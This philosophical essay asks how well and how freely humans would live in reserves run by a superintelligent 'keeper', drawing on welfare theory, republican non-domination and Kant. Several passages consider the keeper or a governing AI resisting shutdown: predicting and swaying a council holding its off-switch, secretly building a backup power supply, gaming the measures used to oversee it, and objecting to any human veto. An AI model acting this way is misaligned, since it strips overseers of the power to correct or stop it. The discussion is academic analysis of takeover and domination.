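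Serene Khader warns that outsiders are often too quick to dismiss what deprived people want. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains her view that such people usually make reasonable choices among poor options. She also thinks that people who fail to want what is good for them in some parts of life generally pursue it in others. She describes three common mistakes, all of which an observer could make when judging a reserve.

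One mistake is to treat a choice between bad options as a full statement of what someone wants. A resident may say she would rather stay only because the keeper shoots people who leave. Another is to overlook a trade-off. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because she could lose her income and her physical safety if she refused her husband. Similarly, a resident might stop asking questions so that the keeper would let her have a child, but still care about the answers. The third is to confuse difference with deprivation. People who spend their days farming and singing may be living well in a way that a visitor from a modern city mistakes for deprivation.

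Khader's definition of an adaptive preference has three parts. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and we believe the person might give it up if she examined it and experienced something better. This works well for women in a village without clean water, but badly for the conditioned reserve. Its residents are healthy and have friends, so their preferences may be consistent with *basic* flourishing. And if the keeper conditioned them so thoroughly that nobody could persuade them to change, their preferences wouldn't count as adaptive, though they would if the conditioning were slightly less thorough. That can't be the right verdict on their welfare, which suggests that we need a view of what is good for people that doesn't depend only on their reactions, even their reactions after persuasion.

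### Which goods survive

Objective-list theories supply such a view, although philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list. Four likely goods are friendship, knowledge, achievement and children.

Friendship survives best. Two people in any of the three reserves can know each other well, help each other and laugh at the same jokes. A keeper would damage friendship if it paid people to inform on their friends, or taught them to police one another, as A. Nobody expects the caretakers to do.

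Residents could have some kinds of knowledge but not others. A resident of either reserve could spend her life studying mathematics, whose theorems are true everywhere, or the anatomy of beetles. In the fenced reserve, she would know that she was missing most of geography and recent history. In the hidden reserve, she would have false beliefs about these subjects. A historian there might spend forty years studying an archive that the keeper had forged, and almost everything in her books would be false.

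Achievement depends partly on knowledge. The historian worked hard and skilfully but didn't achieve what she thought she had, whereas a doctor in the same town who set a child's broken leg did. The keeper could do both jobs better, but that needn't make their work pointless, since people still climb mountains that they could reach by helicopter. Free people alongside a superintelligence would face the same problem. The keeper would do more damage by arranging people's successes than by outperforming them. If it released a fever so that a young scientist could enjoy curing it, her cure would be real but the danger would have been unnecessary.

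The reserve of 40,000 could limit births and still offer most people a family. In a population of constant size where nearly everyone grows up, couples have about two children each on average, whether people live for 80 years or 400. People who wanted five would lose out, and so would those who had to wait a century for their turn.

A. Nobody's caretakers might fare worse. The AI might use drugs or genetic changes to weaken their wish for children, or produce the next generation in artificial wombs. According to A. Nobody, neither would be likely to work smoothly, because people might feel alienated without families. Even if the drugs worked perfectly and no one minded, the loss would be large under an objective list theory that includes raising children, though there would be no loss under a theory that counts only people's present desires.

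Some people find it absurd, or snobbish, to say that a thing is good for someone who neither enjoys nor wants it. A *hybrid* theory avoids this objection by counting knowledge or friendship as good for a person only when she enjoys or wants it. But on this theory, the keeper could reduce what a resident was missing by making her indifferent to it. A hybrid theory based on what she would want if she were well informed would be harder for the keeper to satisfy by shaping her tastes.

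Many lists also include running one's own life, so on those lists a lack of freedom makes residents' lives go worse. Residents may also have a claim to freedom even where it does nothing for their welfare.

### Elephants and nursing homes

No one has studied humans under a superintelligent keeper, so the nearest evidence on how well people would live in comfort but without control over their lives comes from zoo animals and old people in institutions.

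Ros Clubb and colleagues (2008), in *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants*, compared female elephants in European zoos with others living elsewhere. Half of the African elephants born in zoos died before they were 17, although they had vets, regular meals and no poachers. In Amboseli National Park in Kenya, the median lifespan was 56 years for elephants that died naturally, and nearly 36 when those killed by people were included.

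*Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits of living in zoos across mammals* (Tidière et al., 2016) reports much better results across more than 50 mammal species. Of these species, 84% did better in zoos than in the wild on at least one measure of survival, such as how long they lived or how late they began to age. Short-lived species that breed quickly gained more than long-lived species with few young, because predators and disease kill so many of the short-lived ones in the wild.

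Humans have long lives and few young, so elephants may be the better guide. But the comparison doesn't show that captivity itself is deadly. Clubb and colleagues also looked at Asian elephants that hauled logs for a timber company in Myanmar. Those elephants belonged to people too, yet their median lifespan was about 42 years, against 19 for Asian elephants born in zoos. Timber elephants usually spend their nights foraging in the forest. Clubb and colleagues suspected that stress, obesity or both were killing the zoo elephants. A superintelligence could easily prevent obesity in humans. It could also treat the illnesses that stress causes, which would lengthen people's lives without necessarily making them less stressed.

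A common defence of captivity, made by the philosopher Michael Leahy, is that animals bred in zoos lose nothing because they have never known freedom. Dale Jamieson, also a philosopher, replies in *Zoos Revisited* that never having known it makes their captivity more tragic, and that living longer or being happier is not the same as being free. Whether or not he is right about the tragedy, growing up in a zoo didn't protect the elephants' health. Asian elephants born in zoos died younger than those taken from the wild, so an animal can evidently be worse off for lacking something it has never had.

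In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of a nursing home in Connecticut. On one floor, the staff told residents that they were responsible for their own lives, and let them choose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. On the other, the staff promised to take good care of residents, gave them plants that the nurses watered, and told them which night they would see the film. Three weeks later, tests and ratings suggested that 93% of the residents with more choice had improved, while 71% of the others had declined.

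After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 people on the floor with more choice had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor. Rodin and Langer first reported this difference as statistically significant, but in 1978 they corrected a miscalculation. A gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in twelve. The study also compared only two floors, so another difference between them, such as a kinder nurse on one, could explain the results. The study is weak evidence that choice keeps people alive, and somewhat better evidence that it makes them more active and cheerful.

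Even if the findings are right, they should worry anyone who hopes that a keeper will find human freedom useful. Letting residents choose a plant took no power away from the nursing home. A keeper could likewise offer people many such choices while still making every important decision itself.

Another study from the same period suggests that people may not always need even that much. Richard Schulz (1976) had students visit residents of a retirement home. Residents who decided when the visits happened did better than those visited at random, but so did residents who only knew in advance when a visitor would come. A reliable keeper could make life very predictable. A follow-up by Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) found that the residents who had benefited declined sharply after the visits ended. People in a reserve might suffer in the same way if their keeper gave them a freedom while it was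 useful and later took it back.

These people had also lived most of their lives elsewhere and knew what it was like to run their own affairs. People born in the conditioned reserve might need less control over their lives to feel well. A superintelligence would be much better than a zoo or a nursing home at finding out what they needed, but it would act on what it found only as far as doing so served its purpose.

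### Ants with human servants

People whose keeper gave them everything they could think to ask for might still miss a great deal, as Vincent Conitzer shows in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Conitzer, a computer scientist, asks whether people could usefully instruct a superintelligence. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans couldn't think of, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants, doing what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts. The humans describe their lives in seven short memoirs.

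In one scenario, humans build bridges for ants and spear anteaters. When a fungus strikes, the colonies collapse because the humans have never studied disease. In another, the humans understand the fungus but may act only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug.

In a later, more cheerful memoir, the humans may do anything they like except change the Ant Hill, which is sacred. They fill Mars with laboratories, expand through the galaxy and plan to steer the Earth to safety as the Sun changes, all to protect the ants. The ants stay in the same hills and never learn what a planet is. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even if this had required slightly different hills.

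The ants in the sacred hill are safe and fed, and their servants can satisfy every want they have. If ants drew up an objective list of the goods they knew, it would probably include food, the brood and a sound hill, and these ants have all of them. Human philosophers also compile their lists from goods that humans have known, so a reserve could provide everything on such a list and still leave out something better that nobody had thought to include.

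In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. A council decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly, though its members disagree about this. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what was good for them.

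Informed-desire theories have a problem when the information would transform the person who received it. This isn't much of a problem in the hidden reserve, because a woman who learned that there was a boundary and a keeper would still be recognisably herself and could tell us what she wanted to do about it.

Humans differ from ants in another way that makes the reserves look worse. No ant could have understood the antifungal drug, but a child in the conditioned reserve could learn physics, history or how to run a town if anyone taught her. Her upbringing has kept her from much of what she could have become. Conitzer's humans are also trying to serve the ants, whereas a keeper that only wanted people to be content would have no reason to look for anything beyond their requests.

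### From worse than nothing to better than most lives today

The worst of the kept lives would have negative welfare on every theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the welfare of someone in the most terrible agony, with no prospect of relief, as negative, meaning that the life is worse for that person than no life at all. Some of the experimental subjects underground might live like this. They would be in pain and want it to stop, and few people would list enough other goods to make up for it. Medicine that prolonged their lives would add to their suffering. At 5 units of pain a year, a subject who died after 40 years would have suffered 200 units, while one kept alive for 400 years would have suffered 2,000.

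On hedonism, the best lives among kept people could be far better than most lives today. Nobody in the conditioned reserve goes hungry, few parents lose a child, and clinics can cure diseases that are incurable now. If the residents also enjoyed their days, they would probably be happier than most people alive in 2026. Lives in the hidden reserve could be equally good.

A theory that counts only present desires puts people in the conditioned reserve near the top of the scale, since they want what they have. It could rank them above a brilliant and energetic person who achieves half of a long list of ambitions. Their position is much less certain if the theory counts informed desires, the ones people would have if they knew all the facts. Some might still choose the reserve, like the mathematician in John Rawls's example, who knows all her options and still wants most of all to count blades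 of grass, but others might be appalled.

On an objective list, the best kept life would probably be in a fenced reserve whose keeper told people the truth and gave them a broad education and real work. People there could easily have better lives than someone today who leaves school at ten and dies of a treatable disease at forty, but they might not have better lives than a healthy, well-educated person who can live where she likes. That would depend on how much weight the list gave to running one's own life, which philosophers disagree about.

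The theories can also give opposite rankings of two people kept by the same AI. A critic kept for her independent judgement might understand her situation better than anyone and be miserable because of it, while a resident of the AI's show village might be delighted with life and understand almost nothing. The villager has the better life according to hedonism, but the critic does according to an objective list theory that gives knowledge enough weight.

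## How free such people could be

The critic and the villager might also differ in how free they are, and which of them is freer depends on what freedom means. In an essay first published in 1958, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished two senses of the word. A person's *negative liberty* is how much she can do without others interfering. Her *positive liberty* depends on who or what determines what she does, and autonomy is one version of it. Recent philosophers have revived another idea from ancient Rome, non-domination, which concerns what others could do to her even if they never do it.

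### Fences, wishes and storms

A keeper's residents might have quite a lot of freedom in the sense of non-interference. The keeper would have no reason to tax them, ban cannabis or require a permit to build a shed. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) describes explicit limits on human freedom as a "weaker version of slavery", but adds that any government limits freedom too. Residents might not be able to leave, but many people alive in 2026 can't simply move to another country either.

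The keeper's fence limits the freedom of a woman in the conditioned reserve even if she has no wish to cross it. If being free only meant that nobody stopped you from doing what you wanted, you could free yourself by wanting less. IEET's *Freedom* gives the example of a prisoner who adapts his wishes to those of the warden, but he is still in prison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), defenders of negative liberty therefore tend to measure freedom by everything a person might want to do, not just what they currently want. By that measure, the fence reduces everyone's freedom equally, whether or not they are content to stay inside.

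The hidden reserve is an island with no fence, but its keeper makes storms that turn back the islanders' ships. If a second island had equally bad weather from natural causes, its people would sail just as far and live much the same lives. The people on the keeper's island would still be less free, because another agent put the obstacle in their way.

Good care can help people do more. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) defines a person's freedom as all the ways of living open to her, given her resources and what she can do with them. In this sense, a resident who can still walk at ninety has more freedom than a woman outside the reserve who can't. But the paper also treats information as a resource, so keeping residents ignorant reduces their freedom even if they have plenty of everything else.

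Autonomy depends on how people come to want what they want. The philosopher John Christman considers a woman who follows the strict religious rules of her community. In his view, whatever she ends up wanting, she is free if she knew of other reasonable ways to live, weighed them up and could really have chosen them, and unfree if others indoctrinated, manipulated or deceived her.

People in the conditioned reserve fail Christman's test because of how the keeper raised them, and people in the hidden reserve fail it because the keeper deceives them. Berlin compared giving up a desire one can't satisfy to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. In the conditioned reserve, the keeper removes the desire instead of the person giving it up. A woman in the fenced reserve knows roughly what she is missing, though she can't choose it, so she could be autonomous about her work, religion and marriage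 but not about where she lives.

Berlin distrusted positive liberty because rulers had claimed to know what people would want if they were fully rational, then forced it on them in the name of freedom. A superintelligence could make this claim more plausibly than any human ruler has, because it might really know that a resident would choose to be a baker if she thought it through. But on Christman's account, forcing her to bake could never make her freer, even if the keeper were right about what she would choose.

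### What a keeper would let people do

A keeper would have different reasons for allowing or forbidding particular liberties, and they would depend on what it wanted people for.

| Liberty | Reason to grant it | Reason to ignore it | Reason to forbid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving about inside | Backup workers must reach what they repair | Land is plentiful and nobody is under study | Separate groups must stay separate |
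| Leaving | Someone who can check demands it | The keeper has people to spare | Leavers take their usefulness with them, or talk |
| Having children | The keeper needs another generation | The population is well below its limit | The reserve is full |
| Research and technology | A backup needs engineers; a watcher wants new ideas | The subject is harmless, like the anatomy of beetles | It could lead to a rival AI or expose a hidden keeper |
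| Privacy | People who know they are being watched behave differently | The keeper has nothing to learn or fear | The keeper is collecting data or expects a plot |
| Collective self-government | A backup must organise itself in an emergency | The matter is local | The people could use it to refuse the keeper |

A keeper that wanted the land for something else might give people less room to move. The 36 square kilometres of artificial farmland that could feed 40,000 people would fit into a square six kilometres across, which an adult could walk across in about an hour and a quarter.

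A keeper that limits births doesn't have to choose the parents. If there is room for 500 births a year, it could pick the mothers itself, give every couple an equal allowance, or let an elected council decide. The population would be the same size in each case, but a couple with an equal allowance would have much more control over their lives than one that had to please the keeper.

The keeper would most predictably ban research on building AI that could rival it. Free people might impose the same ban on themselves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement calling for international action to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence. But free people could lift their ban if they changed their minds. A hidden keeper would have to forbid much more, including good telescopes and perhaps the serious study of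 ocean storms.

Residents might run most of their own affairs. Jamieson, in *Against Zoos*, observes that captivity restricts where animals go and mostly prevents them from gathering their own food and developing their own social orders. People in a reserve could still do both. A keeper gains nothing by setting school timetables or choosing the mayor, so residents could have elections, courts and newspapers, although they couldn't vote to end the reserve.

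The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* uses a colony to explain what such people lack. An empire has unlimited authority over the colony but mostly neglects it. The colonists revolt, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. Many people would say the colony has become freer, even though the colonists face more interference. In 1769 Joseph Priestley made a similar point about Britain's lightly governed American colonies, arguing that a power that can make people pay one penny can make them pay their last.

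Self-government might also make some residents less free, because neighbours can be as oppressive as a king. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any one of its members. In a reserve, the keeper could protect a man whose town had turned against him, but he would be safer only because something stronger than all his neighbours had taken his side.

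### The kindly master

Republican philosophers think of political freedom as non-domination. One of their standard examples is a slave whose master is well-meaning and mostly leaves him alone. If freedom is non-interference, this slave is freer than one with a cruel master, and a slave becomes freer as he learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans find both conclusions absurd because the slaves, though better off, are still slaves. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that he had hated slavery itself and not "its mere incidents".

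In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who could fire an employee for her political opinions but lets her speak as she likes at election time. She has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks with his permission. Pettit is mainly concerned with power over the *basic liberties*, which are choices people need to flourish in their society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and what contracts to make.

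In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Even a dog with the run of the house runs about only for as long as its owner lets it. Applied to a reserve, the argument goes like this:

1. The keeper can interfere in the most important choices of the people it keeps.
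2. Nothing that these people control would stop it.
3. Anyone in that position is unfree, whether or not the interference ever happens.
4. So kept people are unfree, however gently the keeper treats them.

A keeper can be people's master, and not just interfere with them, even though it is a machine. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could reduce domination, partly because algorithms have no will. A program that applies fixed rules to loan applications may have no will, although the bank officials behind it could still dominate borrowers. But a keeper is an agent by Pettit's definition, because it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of the world, and it does this better than people do.

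The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks people mainly object to ranking beneath another person, a relation he thinks can hold only between human beings. On this view, a keeper couldn't make residents its own inferiors, but it could make some inferior to others by putting a few in charge. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, so his view offers the residents little comfort.

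### A gap that no reform can close

People who live under an institution that is too powerful usually try to change the second premise by limiting the institution's mandate, setting up oversight or replacing its officials. Rost explains that legislators may know less economics than a central bank does, but with help from their own staff they can tell whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint someone else. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis. He resolved it in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost says such arrangements worked partly because other Romans could have punished a dictator who stayed on.

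Rost then considers giving a superintelligence a limited role in government. A constitution restricts it, people periodically decide whether to renew its authority, and they have a formal power to shut it down. Rost even assumes that the AI is trying to do its job. But these safeguards work only if people can judge what the AI does and could actually shut it down. A much more capable AI could influence the measures people judged it by, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures were any good. Rost concludes that institutional reform "loses its target" because the source of domination is the gap in ability itself.

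Suppose the 40,000 residents elect a council that holds a switch to turn the keeper off. The keeper could predict how each member would vote, win over the doubtful ones or secretly build a second power supply. It also starts from a far stronger position than Rost's AI, since nobody appointed it and no constitution restricts it.

However, greater ability doesn't by itself give power over others. A chess champion doesn't have power over a beginner, and a brilliant AI that could only answer questions about one narrow subject might not dominate anyone. Rost must also assume that a sufficiently able AI in government could get round any barrier people put up. That assumption is hard to test in advance, but it is fairly safe for a keeper, which has already taken over.

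Rost also considers the objection that a negative result was inevitable, since the tests come from theories of democracy that assume rulers and ruled have similar minds. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any much abler ruler could ever pass them. Rost thinks philosophers will need a new account of what it would mean to contest such a ruler's decisions.

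A keeper would have a reason to preserve its advantage. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI pursuing a goal has grounds to object to people who can overrule it, because it can't put a limit on the chance that they will. It needn't think badly of them. In the keeper's sums, a human veto adds to the risk *R* and would have to be very useful to be worth granting. (*The Veto Variable* also notes that a human veto would itself be uncontrolled power over the AI. If the AI were the kind of being that non-domination protects, people would be dominating it.)

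### Does only the probability matter?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the third premise. They think a person is unfree to the extent that others will probably interfere with her, and that power nobody is likely to use takes away almost none of her freedom. Kramer's example is a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but leaves them alone. Goldwater explains that, for Carter and Kramer, a slave's unfreedom depends on how likely interference is, while Pettit thinks it follows from what slavery is.

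Suppose a keeper lets its residents travel, but there is a 1% chance each year that it will stop letting them. A resident then has about a 60% chance of being able to travel throughout the next fifty years. In a democracy where the government has a 2% chance each year of closing the borders, a citizen's chance is only about 36%. If only probability matters, the resident has more freedom to travel. On Pettit's view, the citizen is freer because she shares control of the government that might close the borders.

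Pettit argues that being in someone's power gives you a reason to complain that is separate from the probability that he will harm you. If a tyrant might one day take over your country, you should worry in proportion to how likely that is. If a tyrant already rules, you can worry about what he will probably do, but you can also object to being in his power now, however unlikely he is to act.

The probability of interference must matter, though. The political scientist Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but only ever beats up the black ones. If uncontrolled power were all that mattered, the white children would have just as much to complain about. Carter and Kramer can also explain part of what is wrong with having a kind master. A free person can speak his mind and go unpunished, but a slave who has to flatter his master can do only one or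 the other.

The two views differ most about a keeper that is almost certain never to interfere. A keeper that values people for their usefulness is unlikely to be that reliable, because it leaves them alone only while doing so serves its purposes. If that may well change, the people it keeps are substantially unfree on Carter and Kramer's view too.

### Gods, aliens and parents

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, thinks Sparrow's argument implies too much. A loving God could interfere with us at any time, and we could neither stop God nor meet God as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. They should also hope that there are no benevolent aliens advanced enough to overpower us, a wish Luck finds suspect.

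Luck concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom, not the most freedom possible. People have optimal freedom when they are as free as they can be while something stronger remains able to interfere when that is right. Suppose people with a friendly superintelligence grow decadent and fearful, and decide to destroy or dominate every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. An AI that could never act against their interests would have to let them, so Luck prefers one that would stop them. Luck compares this to family life. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive the children of good care and intimacy.

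Luck accepts that such a being would make us less free but denies that this would make its existence bad. The defence also covers only a being that interferes for the right reasons, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would do so. The keeper of the reserve interferes when it is useful, so someone who would welcome Luck's God has no reason to welcome the keeper. Parents are also a poor comparison because courts can take children away from abusive parents and children grow up, while the residents' descendants would still be under the keeper's power in 400 years.

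### Promises, rivals and a way out

Republicans want to reduce a master's control over his slaves, by limiting his power or by making them less dependent on him, rather than advise the slaves to hope for a nicer master.

A promise does neither if the keeper can break it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit thinks an agent's inner restraint reduces domination only if it disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. A keeper that rewrote its code so it couldn't harm people, as Matolcsi's bargain requires, might pass this test. Sparrow doubts that people could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether something that can't form certain desires is an agent at all. Luck answers that most of us can't form the desire to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. A superintelligence might impose the limit on itself,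 since in Thompson's model it has a motive to commit to rules when it depends on what people produce.

Republicans disagree about whether this would be enough. Some think power stops being arbitrary when effective, publicly known rules restrict it. Others think the people affected have to control it themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob doesn't dominate her when he refuses, because he is following her instructions. A keeper that binds itself is instead following instructions it wrote. If one of those instructions permanently fixed births at 500 a year, people would have to live with that limit, and even the keeper couldn't relax it.

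Rival keepers might protect people by checking each other. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different goals could reduce the problem of domination. Suppose two keepers share the Earth, and each would defend the reserve if the other attacked it. Neither could then interfere with the residents at will, but the residents would be safe only while the keepers disagreed.

On the usual republican view, two agents don't dominate a person just because they could join forces against him, or everyone would dominate everyone. They do dominate him if they are already poised to act together, like diners in an expensive restaurant who would all back the first one to order a homeless man out. Two superintelligences could presumably agree much faster than the diners.

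A right to leave would make people less dependent on their keeper, and Kolodny finds hierarchies less objectionable when people can readily escape them. But Pettit, whom Hamilton quotes, thinks freedom requires "not just that the doors be open but that there be no doorkeeper". If the keeper can stop people from leaving whenever it likes, they leave only with its permission. The right is secure only if something prevents the keeper from doing this. For the right to be worth having, people would also need somewhere to go, and a mother would need to be able to take her children with her.

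Leaving one keeper might just mean moving to another. Some nineteenth-century American labour reformers made this complaint about wage work, arguing that a worker could leave any particular boss but couldn't live without one, because a few people owned all the land and tools. A choice of keepers could still get people better treatment. If 2% of the residents left each year and births only matched deaths, a reserve would lose half its people in about 34 years, so a keeper that needed them would have to make them want to stay.

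### Being watched

A superintelligence could probably watch everyone in a reserve all the time. The effect on them would depend largely on whether they knew about it.

People who know that they are being watched behave differently, even if nobody interferes with them. Hamilton describes a man who uses a private browser to shop for an engagement ring, because advertisements on other devices might spoil the surprise. Residents would have no such way to hide from the keeper. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that telling a rude joke about the keeper would lose her permission to have a second child. She will probably keep the joke to herself, and so will her neighbours. The keeper would then have silenced them all without doing anything, even though it might not have minded the joke.

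Pettit proposes an *eyeball test* for freedom, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye with no good reason for fear or deference. Sparrow points out that looking into a superintelligence's cameras is unlikely to make anyone feel like its equal. He expects people to pander to it as dogs do to their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while they worry about how it will react.

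Known surveillance would have some benefits, since few people would get away with beating their children. But it would make autonomy harder, because people often need to try out an opinion in private before they know whether they hold it. The keeper could promise to look only for weapons and AI research, but residents would have no way to check, so a cautious one would act as if the keeper saw everything.

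If the keeper hides, as Tegmark's protector god does, people joke and plot as they would without one. As far as they can tell, they pass the eyeball test with everyone they have met. A hidden keeper that only watched would leave their negative liberty almost intact.

A hidden keeper usually does more than watch, though. Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, so the keeper interferes with a sailor when it lets her think the storms are natural and she gives up. It also dominates her, since people can be in another's power without knowing it. Pettit argues that someone who finds out afterwards will recognise that she wasn't fully free at the time. But Kolodny's kind of inferiority exists only where people are aware of it, so even a hidden human ruler couldn't make the sailor inferior in this sense.

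Known surveillance makes daily life more anxious than hidden surveillance does, but it leaves people able to object. If people don't know that a ruler exists, they can't argue with it, judge its record or ask it to stop. If they later found out about it, they would also have to reconsider their own pasts. For example, a woman who got her job forty years ago because her rival fell ill could never again be sure that the illness was chance.

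## Whether it matters why one is looked after

A woman who discovers that a keeper has run her country all along might want to know why it looked after people there, even if the reason made no difference to her life. Imagine two reserves where people live identical lives, with the same friends, the same number of children and a fence in the same place. One keeper is fond of its residents and values them for their own sake. The other is calculating and values them only for their use, which by an enormous coincidence requires exactly the same care. None of the residents know which keeper they have. Is anything worse under the calculating one?

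### The same life twice

Suppose humans live in two reserves, one kept because its residents are useful and the other because the keeper is fond of them. If the residents have the same pleasures, knowledge and choices, it may seem obvious that neither group is worse off. Both groups live under domination, since the fond keeper could also interfere whenever it liked. If only welfare and freedom matter, someone choosing which reserve to be born in has no reason to prefer either.

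We often judge ordinary cases this way, saying that someone did the right thing for the wrong reason. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges children the fair price out of self-interest. The children get the same sweets for the same money as they would from an honest man. Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, adds a would-be hero who searches parks for unconscious joggers to resuscitate because he wants to be famous. The joggers he saves survive, just as they would if a kind stranger had saved them.

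But on some theories, the residents' welfare differs slightly between the two reserves. Suppose a woman believes that her keeper loves her, and being loved by it matters a great deal to her. Her wish to be loved is fulfilled in only one of the reserves, though she never finds out. If Kagan's deceived businessman had a worse life than he thought, so does she under the calculating keeper. Her neighbour, who has never thought about the keeper's feelings, loses nothing in this way.

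### Merely as a means

On Kant's view, the calculating keeper wrongs even the neighbour. His *formula of humanity* (1785) requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By humanity he meant the capacity to set one's own aims and act on rational principles. Fahmy (2023) points out in *Never Merely as a Means* that the formula allows us to use people. Waiters, for instance, use customers to get tips, and customers use waiters to get dinner.

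Kant also contrasted price with dignity. If a thing has a price, something equivalent can replace it. Human beings have dignity, which Philosophy Now's *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity* describes as "above all price". The calculating keeper treats its residents as if they had a price, because it would replace them with anything that did their job with fewer resources.

Philosophers disagree about what "merely" adds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, much of the debate comes from Kant's example of a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing he won't. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to this. Onora O'Neill takes him to mean that you use someone merely as a means if she has no chance to consent, and that she has no chance to consent if her refusal wouldn't stop you. A mugger, for example, will take his victim's wallet whatever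 she says. The residents are in the same position as the victim, since the calculating keeper would go on using them even if they all refused.

This test seems to condemn too much. A passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger can't get her consent either, and he does nothing wrong. Kleingeld answers that he isn't using her, because he acts for her sake. The fond keeper could say the same, although it could have asked its residents, who are awake. We could accuse it of running their lives without permission, but not of using them.

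A keeper can also benefit from people without using them merely as means. A runner who enjoys a stranger's singing as she passes isn't using him at all. In a harder case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lost hikers secretly follow a man who knows the way down a mountain. They use his knowledge and give him no chance to refuse, yet many people see nothing wrong with it. A keeper that only watched a society from a distance would resemble the hikers, but one that fenced people in and limited their births because it wanted a backup would not.

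Derek Parfit suggested a more lenient test. On his view, you don't use people merely as means if you try, and manage, to use them only in ways they would have sufficient reason to accept. Residents might well have sufficient reason to accept a comfortable reserve. But his test may also excuse a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses his organs to save five others. The patient has some reason to agree, since five people would live, even if he is begging for his life.

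Even if the residents learned what they were being kept for and actually agreed to it, their keepers might still be just using them. In an example from the philosopher Nancy Davis, a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and accepts it, but many people would still say that he is just using her.

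For Kleingeld, the fault in using someone merely as a means lies in the reasoning of the person who does it. You avoid this fault only if, as a matter of moral principle, you make the use depend on the other person's genuine consent. Suppose a dictator performs dangerous medical experiments on prisoners, and one of them happens to approve of the research. The dictator still uses him merely as a means, because she would have experimented on him without his approval. A slave owner who lets the people he enslaves rest in the midday heat gives them something they want, but he still decides whether they rest.

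The calculating keeper can't meet this standard. It would have to stop using people who refused, on principle rather than because unwilling people are less useful, and a keeper with that principle would no longer value people only for their use.

This explains what is wrong with the keeper better than it explains what the residents have lost. Parfit imagines a gangster who regards a barista as a mere tool and would treat her in whatever way suited him. He pays for his coffee and leaves. His attitude is ugly, but he seems to have done her no wrong. The barista might still care that he would have robbed her if that had suited him better.

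### What would have happened

Philip Pettit's book *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) addresses such questions. In *Restating the claims* (2018), Pettit explains that love provides the simple benefit of care, honesty that of truth-telling and respect that of restraint. But caring for someone as things are is not enough to give her love. You must also be disposed to care for her if things were different, as long as she still needed it, nothing more important stood in the way and you were still able to.

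In Oscar Wilde's play *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Gwendolen adores a man she believes is called Ernest. If she would leave him on learning that his name is Jack, we may doubt that she loves him. Hurley, in a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, describes two people who tell you the same truth, one from honesty and the other because it happens to benefit them. Both give you the same information, but the second would deceive you whenever that benefited them more.

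If somebody invented a machine that could do everything the residents are kept to do, the calculating keeper would abandon them, while the fond one would go on looking after them. On Pettit's view, the calculating keeper's residents are missing something today, even if nobody ever invents the machine and the difference never affects anyone's life.

It is not obvious why an event that never happens should matter, especially if it was always very unlikely. Pettit's answer is similar to the one he gives about tyrants. He argues that we get vaccinated to make an illness less likely, but when a danger depends on someone else's will, we want protection from that person even if they will probably behave well.

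The reason someone is looked after does matter, but perhaps not only because it affects her security. A resident with a one in a billion chance of being abandoned by her keeper has no more to fear from it than from an equally unlikely asteroid strike. If the keeper bothers her more, it is probably because its willingness to abandon her shows something about how it regards her now.

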